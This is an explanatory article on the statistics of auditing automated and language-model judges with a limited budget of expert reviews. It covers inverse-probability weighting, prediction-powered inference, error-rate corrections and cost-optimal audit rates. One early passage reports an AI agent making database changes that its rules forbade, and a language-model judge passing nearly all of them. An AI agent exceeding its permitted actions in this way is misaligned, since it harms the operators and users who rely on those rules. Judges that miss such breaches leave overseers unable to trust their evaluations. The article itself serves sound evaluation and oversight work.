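# Auditing automated judges on a limited human budget: which outputs to check and what the errors show

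## Automated judges, human audits and the budget that limits them

An automated judge is a model or program that scores outputs, or marks them pass or fail, in place of a person. The outputs may be chat replies, summaries, mathematical proofs or software changes. Some judges are ordinary programs, such as a suite of tests that a code change must pass. Many newer ones are large language models, which read an output together with grading instructions and return a score. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for people who use these models as judges, attributes their popularity to scale, low cost and a reputation for agreeing with human graders. It also describes the usual routine, in which a team tunes a judge, runs it over every case, and then reports how well its scores correlate with some reference.

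An audit is an expert's review of one output that the judge has already scored. Audits are slow and expensive, so a team can usually audit only a fraction of its outputs and must choose which ones.

Automated judges and experts can differ by a lot. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and its judge is a program that runs tests on the code change an AI model proposes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR paid four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. Averaged over five AI models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.2 points.

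The maintainers were also an imperfect standard. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If their acceptance rates are rescaled so that 68% becomes 100%, the gap shrinks to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not be merged. That standard error excludes the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is about 7 points with 47 changes.

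Running a judge a second time does not replace this kind of check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 episodes in which an AI agent handled airline and retail requests and a language model judged the transcripts. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In 11 episodes the agent made a database change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them.

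### Scores, outcomes and residuals

F is the judge score, which the judge gives to every output on a scale from 0 to 1. Y is the verified outcome, the score that the expert gives in an audit, on the same scale. We treat Y as the target of measurement, although another expert might have scored the output differently, as METR's 68% suggests, and no formula below corrects for that. The residual, Y − F, is negative where the judge's score was too high and positive where it was too low.

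Suppose a company has 1,000 replies from a support chatbot and a judge that passes (F = 1) or fails (F = 0) each one. The figures are invented. The company would have to audit every reply to fill in the two middle columns.

| | Expert would pass | Expert would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Judge fails | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The judge's pass rate is 80% and the true one is 70%. The residual is −1 for the 120 wrong passes, +1 for the 20 wrong fails and 0 for the other 860 replies, so it averages −0.10. This gives the identity on which everything else rests:

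average Y = average F + average (Y − F)

0.70 = 0.80 + (−0.10)

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its method for comparing call-centre and similar systems on the same identity, written with expected values as E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F]. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any judge, even a useless one that scores every output 0.5. It is useful because it separates the average judge score, E[F], which the company can calculate from all 1,000 replies, from the average residual, E[Y − F], which it can learn about only through audits. The audit budget therefore goes towards estimating the residual.

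How well a limited number of audits pins down the average residual depends on how much the residuals vary. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean. Here 140 of the 1,000 residuals have a square of 1 and the rest a square of 0, so

Var(Y − F) = 0.14 − (−0.10)² = 0.13

The standard error is the typical distance between the average over n randomly chosen audits and the average over all outputs:

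SE = √(variance / n)

With 100 audits, the standard error is √(0.13/100), or about 0.036. If the audits turn up 12 wrong passes and 2 wrong fails, the company's corrected pass rate is 70%, give or take about 7 points at the usual 95% level, and the judge's 80% lies outside that range. If the company had ignored the judge and averaged the 100 expert verdicts, the variance would have been that of Y, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error 0.046. (Both standard errors are slightly too large, because 100 audits cover a tenth of the replies.) The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many audits, as long as they remain a small share of the replies.

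### The order of events

Ao and colleagues set out a fixed sequence for each output, and the later corrections depend on keeping to it:

1. A candidate, meaning one of the models, prompts or system designs under comparison, produces an output.
2. The judge scores it, which gives F.
3. The team sets an audit probability π for this output and records it.
4. A random draw with that probability decides whether the output goes to an expert.
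5. If it does, the expert reviews it and gives Y. Otherwise Y stays unknown.

The audit rate ρ is the average share of judged outputs that go to an expert. If the company sets π = 0.1 for every reply, ρ is 0.1 and the company should expect about 100 audits, although deciding separately for each reply could easily produce 90 or 110. A company with a hard cap can instead draw exactly 100 replies at random, and π is still 0.1 for each. π can also vary across outputs. A reply that looks doubtful might get 0.5 and a routine one 0.05.

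The audit probability π may depend on the judge score, the topic, the length or the results of earlier audits, but not on Y. It must also stay above some minimum, called the audit floor, for every output, because audits give no information about the residuals of a type of output that experts never check. Recording π matters because a plain average of selectively chosen audits can be biased no matter how many there are.

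In METR's study, maintainers reviewed essentially every AI change that had passed the tests, so π was 1 for those changes. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected the changes that had failed. Maintainers looked at 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. But these 31 changes came from a pilot and a secondary check and were not randomly drawn, so their π is unknown and they support the assumption only weakly.

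An expert who reads the judge's verdict before reviewing an output may lean towards it, and the residuals will then be too small. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which checked the tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, engineers formed their own view of each task before using the automated analysis.

Statisticians would call this arrangement two-stage sampling. Investigators take a cheap measurement of every case, then an expensive one of a subsample, which they select with probabilities they control. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes this design, in which the expert ratings remain part of the final estimate and the judge's ratings make it more precise. It would replace the common practice of collecting expert ratings on whatever cases are convenient, checking that the judge agrees with them often enough, and then relying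 on the judge alone.

### What a fixed budget buys

Let c_F be the cost of judging one output and c_Y the cost of one audit. For N judged outputs and n audits,

total cost = c_F × N + c_Y × n

or, on average, N × (c_F + ρ × c_Y). Ao and colleagues use $0.01 for a judge call and $0.20 for an expert review as their example, a ratio of 1 to 20. At those prices the company pays $10 to judge its 1,000 replies and $20 for 100 audits, $30 in all. Auditing every reply would bring the total to $210. The two kinds of spending are equal when ρ is 5%, and above that rate most of the money goes to people.

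The ratio is only an illustration, and for skilled work it probably greatly understates the relative cost of human checking. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade university-level proofs that five AI models had written for 272 problems. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or about three-quarters of an hour per proof if each proof had one grader. It showed that one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid between $0.0016 and $0.162 per proof, depending on the judge. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, three-quarters of an hour of expert time costs $30, so the ratio is about 1 to 185 for the most expensive judge and nearly 1 to 19,000 for the cheapest.

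Reviewers' time, rather than money, often limits the number of audits. A call-centre supervisor, in an example from Ao and colleagues, may review a few dozen calls a day out of thousands, and a moderation team may review a few hundred posts out of millions. A cheaper judge lets the team judge more outputs but doesn't increase the number it can audit. For most purposes, then, the budget is best treated as a fixed number of audits, n.

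### Three aims for the same audits

A company with a budget of 100 audits needs different audits depending on whether it wants to estimate the chatbot's true pass rate, find the replies that the judge got wrong, or learn which of several chatbots is best.

When a judge is used to estimate an average, only the net error matters, because wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. Grayzel tested ways of combining verdicts from three inexpensive judges on 1,000 Olympiad-style proofs that experts had already graded. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof produced 45 wrong passes and 76 wrong fails, calculated from the precision and recall that Grayzel reports. Despite these 121 errors, the overall pass rate was 31.0% against the experts' 34.1%, about 3 points too low. A simple majority vote produced 107 wrong passes and 30 wrong fails. It agreed with the experts almost as often (86.3% against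 87.9%), but its pass rate was 41.8%, nearly 8 points too high. A team estimating an average therefore needs to audit outputs from every part of the pool, including those where the judge seems reliable, because errors there affect the average as much as errors anywhere else.

An auditor looking for wrong verdicts wants to find as many errors per audit as possible, so an audit that confirms the judge is wasted. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the problem at MagicSchool, a company whose school software handles millions of messages a month. Judges flagged suspect messages for analysts, and at first only 0.6% of the flagged messages were real failures. Changes to the judges and their instructions raised that share to 49%.

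Checking only the outputs that a filter flags does not give a trustworthy total of errors. In OpenAI's check of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. That count leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed. Similarly, a judge's error rate on disputed answers cannot be taken as its rate on all answers. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), two judges gave different verdicts on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers to mathematics problems, or about 8%. Two mathematicians checked 100 of the disputed answers. Excluding those with faulty problems or reference answers, one of the judges, Omni-Judge, was wrong on 96.4%.

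When the aim is to pick the best candidate, the judge's errors matter only if they differ between candidates. If a judge overrates every chatbot by 10 points, the ranking is correct without a single audit. But suppose the company has a second chatbot with a judged pass rate of 76% and an average residual of −0.02. Its true rate is 74%, so it beats the first chatbot's 70% despite its lower judged score. In practice, changing the judge can change which candidate ranks first. When Ballon and colleagues had the same two judges score five AI models, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge. Ao and colleagues prove that judge scores alone, however many, cannot guarantee the right choice when the bias may differ between candidates. Audits are most useful for candidates that could still turn out to be best, and a chatbot that is clearly out of the running needs few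 of them, however inaccurate its judged pass rate.

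## Correcting the judge's average with selectively chosen audits

Expert reviewers usually prefer to audit outputs where the judge is likely to be wrong. Those outputs are unrepresentative, so a plain average of the reviewers' scores no longer estimates the true average.

Suppose the company judges a new batch of 1,000 chatbot replies, again with invented figures. The judge passes 700 and fails 300. The company trusts the fails less, so it audits each failed reply with probability 0.5 and each passed reply with probability 0.1. The last two columns give the expected numbers of audits.

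| | Replies | Good | Bad | π | Audited, good | Audited, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 700 | 630 | 70 | 0.1 | 63 | 7 |
| Judge fails | 300 | 60 | 240 | 0.5 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 310 | | 93 | 127 |

The judge's pass rate of 70% is close to the true rate of 69%. But the experts pass only 93 of the 220 replies they audit, or 42%. Replies the judge failed make up 30% of the batch but 68% of the audits.

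A larger batch audited at the same rates would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Ao and colleagues show that the plain average of audited outcomes converges to

E[πY] / E[π]

This average weights each output's Y by π, its chance of being audited. Here it is (0.1 × 630 + 0.5 × 60) / (0.1 × 700 + 0.5 × 300) = 93/220. It equals the true average only if π and Y are uncorrelated, as they are when every output has the same π.

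Averaging the residuals instead of the scores doesn't help. The audits contain 7 residuals of −1 and 30 of +1, so their plain average is about +0.10. Adding that to the judge's 70% gives 80%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

The same mistake can reverse a ranking. Ao and colleagues construct an example in which two candidates have judge scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the team audits every output that scores above 0.5 but only 10% of the rest. Candidate 1's verified outcome always equals its judge score, so its true average is 0.5. Candidate 2's verified outcome is 1 when the judge score is 0.5 or less, and 1 minus the judge score otherwise, so its true average is 0.625. The audited averages, however, converge to 0.70 for candidate 1 and 0.32 for candidate 2. The team would therefore choose the worse candidate, and auditing more outputs in the same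 way would only make it more confident in that choice.

### Weighting each audit by 1/π

The remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each audited residual 1/π times. An audited pass then stands for 10 passes and an audited fail for 2 fails. The company's estimate of the average residual becomes

(−7 × 10 + 30 × 2) / 1,000 = −0.01

and 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69, the correct rate. The divisor is the number of judged replies, not the number of audits. If A is 1 for an audited output and 0 for any other, the general formula for N judged outputs is

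estimate = (1/N) × Σ [F + (A/π) × (Y − F)]

To see why this works, take a single output and treat its Y and F as fixed numbers. With probability π the company audits it, and the correction term is (Y − F)/π. With probability 1 − π the company leaves it alone, and the term is 0. The expected value of the term is therefore

π × (Y − F)/π + (1 − π) × 0 = Y − F

The π cancels and adding F leaves Y, so each output contributes its own verified outcome on average, including outputs that no expert sees. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, meaning that it is right on average over all the random draws the company might have made.

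Any single draw can still miss. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the variance of this estimator, which in the notation used here is

Var = (1/N) × ( Var(Y) + E[(Y − F)² × (1/π − 1)] )

The Var(Y) term would remain even if experts reviewed everything, because the 1,000 replies are a sample of what the chatbot could produce. The other term comes from auditing only some of the replies, and it is large when the judge makes big errors on outputs that the company seldom audits. Each of the 70 wrong passes adds 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 to the sum used to compute this term, and each of the 60 wrong fails adds 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The total is 690, so the standard error from auditing alone is √690 / 1,000, or 2.6 percentage points. Giving every reply an equal 22% chance of being audited would have reduced this to 2.1 points for the same number of audits. The company's suspicion of the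 fails therefore led it to a poor choice of π, which made the estimate less precise but did not bias it.

### When the weighting fails

The π in the formula must be the probability the company actually used. If the company loses its records and assumes 0.22 for every reply, it again gets the wrong answer of 80%. Here it could reconstruct the rates from the counts, 70 audits of 700 passes and 150 of 300 fails. It could not easily do so if π had also depended on topic, length or a supervisor's unrecorded hunch.

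Every π must also be above zero. If the company never audits fails, the correction is −70/1,000 and the estimate is 63%, which would be right only if all 300 fails were correct. The audits are consistent with any true rate from 63% to 93%, and auditing more passes would not narrow that range.

A very small π satisfies the condition but can still make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the company audits each fail with probability 0.01. Each wrong fail it finds then counts 100 times and raises the estimate by 10 points. There is a 55% chance that it finds none of the 60 wrong fails, in which case its estimate will be around 63%. Its calculated standard error will also be too small, because the audits include none of those errors. A minimum audit probability well above zero protects against this.

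Finally, given the information used to set π, the draw must not depend on the unseen outcome. Suppose customers complain about some of the bad replies, and reviewers add these to the random draw. A bad reply that the judge passed now has, say, a 20% chance of review but is still logged at 10%. The company finds 14 wrong passes instead of 7, its correction becomes (−140 + 60)/1,000 = −0.08, and its estimate falls to 62%. The company can use complaints that arrive before the draw by giving those replies a higher π and recording it. Reviewers who quietly skip difficult cases create the same problem, since the cases they skip may differ from the ones they complete.

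### Using a calibrated judge score

The formula works with any prediction of Y in place of F, as long as the company fixes the prediction before it draws the audit. A natural choice is a calibrated judge score, m, which the company fits from earlier audits:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [m + (A/π) × (Y − m)]

Suppose earlier audits show that experts pass 90% of the replies the judge passes and 20% of those it fails. The company sets m to 0.9 for replies the judge passes and 0.2 for those it fails. The average of m over the batch is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the expected correction is zero. The standard error from auditing falls from 2.6 points to 2.5. The gain is small because this judge's pass rate was already nearly right. It would be larger for a judge that gave 0.9 to replies that experts pass only half the time.

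Now suppose the earlier audits came from a very different product and gave values of 0.6 and 0.5 for m. The average of m is then 57%, which is far too low. But the audited residuals average +0.12 after weighting, so the expected estimate is again 69%. The poor fit raises the standard error to 3.5 points. The estimate stays unbiased because m enters the formula twice, once added in full and once subtracted with an expected weight of 1, so it cancels in expectation just as F did.

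Ao and colleagues prove this for a prediction that the team keeps updating. Their example is a straight line, a + λF, cut off at 0 and 1, with a and λ refitted as audits come back. The team may use each audit to improve the predictions for later outputs, but not the prediction for the audited output itself.

The restriction matters because a flexible model can memorise the audited outcomes. If it reproduces them all exactly, its residuals on those replies are zero, so the correction is zero and the model's mistakes on the other replies remain in the estimate. Ordinary overfitting has the same effect to a lesser degree. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) examines the dependence that arises when some of the labelled data used to correct a predictor were also used to train it. A team with no earlier audits can use cross-fitting, which splits the current audits into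 parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a model fitted on the others.

### Prediction-powered inference and its ancestors

If every output has the same π, the weighted formula reduces, as Zrnic and Candès note, to the estimator used in prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the framework for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few laboratory measurements, for example of protein structures. For an average, PPI takes the mean prediction over a large unlabelled set and adds the mean residual from a small labelled one. Its approximate 95% interval is

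estimate ± 1.96 × √( Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N )

where n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. The basic method assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population and that the predictor was fitted on other data. It assumes nothing about how good the predictor is. (The interval is meant for a single look at the results; a team that checks repeatedly needs a wider one.)

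A bad judge can nevertheless make PPI less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. If the judge decided by coin flip, Var(Y − F) in the running example would be 0.46, more than twice the 0.21 for Var(Y). Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a weight, λ, to the judge's contribution. With randomly chosen audits, one way to write the estimate is

average Y in the audits + λ × (average F over all outputs − average F in the audits)

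Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Any value chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best value depends on how closely F tracks Y. In the running example, experts pass 90% of the outputs the judge passes and 20% of those it fails, so the best λ is the difference, 0.7. Using this λ is equivalent to using the calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.2. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass/fail outcomes, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise in large samples as an efficient estimator built on E[Y | F], the ideal calibrated score. In practice teams estimate λ from the audits, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that using the same labelled cases to choose λ and compute the estimate can inflate the variance.

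Survey statisticians developed much of this decades earlier. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI estimate of a mean is algebraically the same as a "difference estimator" published in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to the generalised regression estimator from the same literature. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues had already acknowledged the link to the difference estimator. Two-stage sampling is also called double sampling or two-phase sampling, and *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) treats PPI within that framework. According to Mozer, the PPI work mainly adds accessible software and extensions to quantities that survey methods did not usually cover.

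In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. Doctors recommend a biopsy to men whose prostate-specific antigen level exceeds a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors verify only positive results, the measured sensitivity is too high and the measured specificity too low.

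A standard correction, from Begg and Greenes, assumes that among patients with the same test result, the unverified have the disease as often as the verified. For the chatbot, this means assuming that 90% of the 630 unaudited passes and 20% of the 150 unaudited fails are good. Adding those 567 and 30 good replies to the 93 found in the audits gives 690, the same total as weighting. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies this method to breast cancer diagnosis and states that the decision to verify must be independent of the disease, given the test result and the other recorded information. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, instead resample the verified patients with inverse-probability weights, under a similar assumption.

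These corrections also work poorly when errors are rare. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* drew that conclusion about tests with few false negatives. The chatbot company has the same problem when it audits 1% of fails, because the whole correction then depends on a handful of cases.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

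Another common method for pass/fail judges works from how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of good outputs it passes, and q₀ its specificity, the share of bad outputs it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate p is made up of correct and false passes:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

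Rogan and Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In the running example, q₁ is 630/690, or 0.913, and q₀ is 240/310, or 0.774. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.774 − 1)/0.687 = 0.69, which is the correct value.

The company has to measure those rates from its audits, and selective auditing distorts them. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 63/93, or 0.677, and a specificity of 120/127, or 0.945. The distortion runs opposite to that in the medical case because the company verifies more negatives than positives. With these rates, the formula gives a true pass rate of 104%. Weighting the counts by 10 and 2 before calculating the rates corrects the distortion.

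Even with random audits, the error-rate formula can be noisy. It divides any error in the measured rates by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a strictly smaller large-sample variance. With 100 random audits and a very large number of judged replies like those in the running example, the standard error would be 4.8 points for the error-rate formula and 3.6 for PPI. Using the audits alone would give 4.6, so here the error-rate formula is slightly worse than having no judge.

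Small label counts make the problem worse. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items that language models recommended matched entries in a catalogue. On MovieLens, one of its datasets, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Error rates may carry over to new data when average residuals do not. Suppose the chatbot's true pass rate falls to 50% next month, while the judge remains just as good at recognising good and bad replies. The judge will then pass 57% of replies. Reusing last month's average residual of −0.01 gives 56%, and reusing last month's calibrated scores gives 60%. The error-rate formula gives the correct 50%, because neither q₁ nor q₀ depends on how many replies are good.

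*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of good answers in the labelled set while about 51% of the test answers were good. The error-rate method's average bias stayed below 0.007. The calibrated score was 0.14 too low when 30% of the labelled answers were good and 0.14 too high when 70% were. This shows the risk of reusing old calibrated scores without new audits. The problem doesn't apply to the weighted formula with fresh audits from the batch being measured, because those audits correct the calibrated score for this kind of shift.

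The error-rate method assumes that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are each the same in the new data as in the old. This fails if a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, or if its correct answers are in a style that the judge tends to mark down. In the recommendation study, the judge's overall error rate was 2.3% on MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) at recognising when two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points, and applied these rates to 65,704 pairs of comments. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both comments came from humans, so the paper describes applying the rates to such pairs as a plausible but untested assumption.

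The error from a mismatch also depends on J. If the judge's specificity for a new chatbot is 10 points lower than the company believes, and 69% of the replies are good, the corrected pass rate will be too high by 0.31 × 0.10 / 0.687, or 4.5 points. With a J of 0.2, the same mismatch would make it 15.5 points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ with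 separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true difference.

If the judge's errors vary with something observable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates within each length group, correcting each group and then averaging. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing any rates, and distrusting shared rates if the two values clearly differ. Shared rates can still mislead when models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The check also requires auditing every model's outputs, which removes much of the reduction in auditing that sharing was meant to provide. A team that has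 drawn those audits with known probabilities can use them directly in the weighted formula, which does not assume that the judge makes the same errors on both models.

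## How much human review a judge can replace

A corrected estimate is worth having only if it costs less than having experts score a random sample and averaging their scores. The saving depends on how well the judge's scores predict the experts' scores.

In the batch from the previous section, experts would pass 90% of the replies that the judge passes and 20% of those it fails. The judge's verdict therefore narrows down the outcome without settling it. The variance of Y splits into a part that the verdict predicts and a part that it doesn't:

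Var(Y) = A + R

In this section, A is the variance of the calibrated judge score, not the marker for audited outputs in the weighting formula. R is the average variance that remains among replies with the same verdict.

A = 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.103

R = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.111

A and R add up to 0.214, which is 0.69 × 0.31. The judge's share, A/(A + R), is 48%. For a pass/fail judge, this share equals r², the squared correlation between F and Y.

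If the company judges N replies and audits each with the same probability ρ, the variance of the calibrated estimate is

(A + R/ρ) / N

All N replies help estimate the predictable part, but only the ρN audited replies help estimate the rest. If judging were free, the company could make N enormous, and the variance would fall to R/n for n audits. Without a judge, the variance would be (A + R)/n. So even a free judge cuts the number of audits by a factor of only 0.214/0.111, or about 1.9.

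### The cheapest audit rate

Real judges cost something, so the company has to choose between judging more replies and auditing a larger share of them. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_F + ρc_Y) replies, and the variance is then (A + R/ρ)(c_F + ρc_Y)/B. Multiplying out the two brackets gives

A·c_F + R·c_Y + ρ·A·c_Y + R·c_F/ρ

Only the last two terms depend on ρ. One rises with ρ and the other falls, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal:

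ρ = √( R·c_F / (A·c_Y) )

If this exceeds 1, the best rate is 1. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result for any cheap rater paired with an expensive one.

At $0.01 per judge call and $0.20 per audit, the best audit rate for the chatbot company is 23%. The table shows what it would pay at other rates to get a standard error of 2 percentage points.

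| Audit rate | Replies judged | Audits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,807 | 290 | $116 |
| 10% | 3,032 | 303 | $91 |
| 23% | 1,452 | 337 | $82 |
| 50% | 812 | 406 | $89 |
| 100% | 535 | 535 | $112 |
| No judge | 0 | 535 | $107 |

The best rate saves 23% compared with human review alone. Anything between 10% and 50% does nearly as well, so the company needs only a rough idea of A and R. But a rate of 5% costs more than having no judge at all, because the company pays to judge thousands of replies whose errors it then barely measures. (The table ignores the cost of producing the replies, which would favour higher rates.)

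Calibration accounts for part of the saving. Without it, the average squared residual of the raw verdicts, 0.13, replaces R, and Var(Y) minus 0.13 replaces A. The best rate is then 28% and the saving is 15%.

When the formula reaches its cap of 1, the company should drop the judge, since it is paying for scores on replies that experts will review anyway. In fact it should drop the judge somewhat earlier. Comparing the lowest achievable cost with the cost of human review shows that a judge pays for itself only if

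r² > 4·c_F·c_Y / (c_F + c_Y)²

If human review costs 20 times as much as the judge, the judge has to predict at least 18% of the variance to save money. At 185 times, the ratio worked out earlier for an expensive judge and expert graders of mathematical proofs, 2% is enough. If the chatbot company's experts cost 185 times as much as its judge, the best audit rate would be about 8% and the saving 40%. At 19,000 times, the saving would be 47%, close to the 48% with a free judge.

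At the best audit rate, the share of the budget spent on audits equals the share of the variance that comes from R/ρ, here 82%. Comparing the two shares is therefore a quick way to check an existing design. *Causal Judge Evaluation* derives its own square-root rule and tests its method on five chatbot configurations, using labels from GPT-5 rather than people that cost 16 times as much as judge scores. With 5% of answers labelled and the calibration shared by all five configurations, labels took about 14% of the budget, but uncertainty in the calibration made up about 90% of the variance, so there were too few labels to estimate each configuration's score precisely.

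The paper nevertheless reports a 14-fold cost reduction for it. That figure is relative to labelling every answer from all five configurations, which would have given much more precise scores. It also depends on a calibration fitted to one configuration carrying over to the others, and in the paper's own check, it did not carry over for one of them.

### Planning the number of reviews

A company often has a fixed pile of outputs and wants to know how many to audit. Kim starts from an ordinary sample-size calculation, which gives the number of human reviews, n\*, that the study would need without a judge. Setting the variance above equal to Var(Y)/n\* and solving for the number of audits gives

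n = n\* × (1 − r²) / (1 − r² × n\*/N)

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, and earlier data suggest an r² of 0.70. With 2,000 judged outputs, 65 reviews are enough. With 400, the formula gives 93, which fits a budget of 100. The study needs at least n\* × (1 − r²), or 60, human reviews no matter how many outputs are judged.

Judging more outputs hardly helps when the judge is weak. If the goal is to match the precision of 100 human reviews and r² is 0.1, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human reviews needed from 95 to 92. With an r² of 0.8, it falls from 33 to 25. The chatbot company would need to audit 374 of its 1,000 replies to match the precision of 535 expert reviews.

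The method's weak point is r², which has to be estimated from a pilot. If the true value in Kim's example were 0.5, the 65 reviews and 2,000 judge scores would be worth about 126 human reviews, well short of 200. A team can guard against this by planning with a pessimistic value, then recalculating r² after the first batch of audits.

### The twofold limit

The factor of 1.9 in the running example is close to the limit of 2 that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove for judges grading models at least as good as themselves (*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ICLR 2025).

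They first show that, for pass/fail outcomes and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased estimate built from the labels and judge verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²). This factor equals (A + R)/R. They then assume that the judge agrees with the true outcome at least half the time, but no more often than the model being graded is right. In that case r² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2.

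If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer also agrees with the experts 90% of the time. The assumption therefore covers judges that are no more accurate than one that passes everything. A judge with 90% accuracy can still be informative. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, it fails all 100 bad ones and 100 good ones. Its passes need no checking, but half of its fails are wrong, and it takes human labels to find that out. The judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8.

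High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge can replace any human review. If experts pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes 90% at random agrees with them 82% of the time and matches their average pass rate, but it saves no human review. Dorner and colleagues prove that such examples exist at every level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

They calculated the best possible factor from the correlations observed in their experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged six models. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the stronger judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot replies, the factor never reached 2 with GPT-4 as the judge. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge,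 the factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which scored about 5% lower than the judge.

The paper also shows why teams need the labels. One figure compares two rankings of the top ten MMLU models on a public leaderboard, one based on the true answers and the other on the answers of the judge, Llama 3 70B. The judge is right on 79% of questions, yet the two rankings differ a great deal. A model loses credit whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, because the judge marks that answer wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers, the judge's ranking is the exact reverse of the true one if every model is right wherever the judge is right.

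### Whether the limit still applies in 2026

Judges have improved a lot since those experiments, but so have the models they grade. The assumption is about how the judge's agreement rate compares with the score of the model being graded, so it will stop applying to better judges only if grading becomes easier relative to answering.

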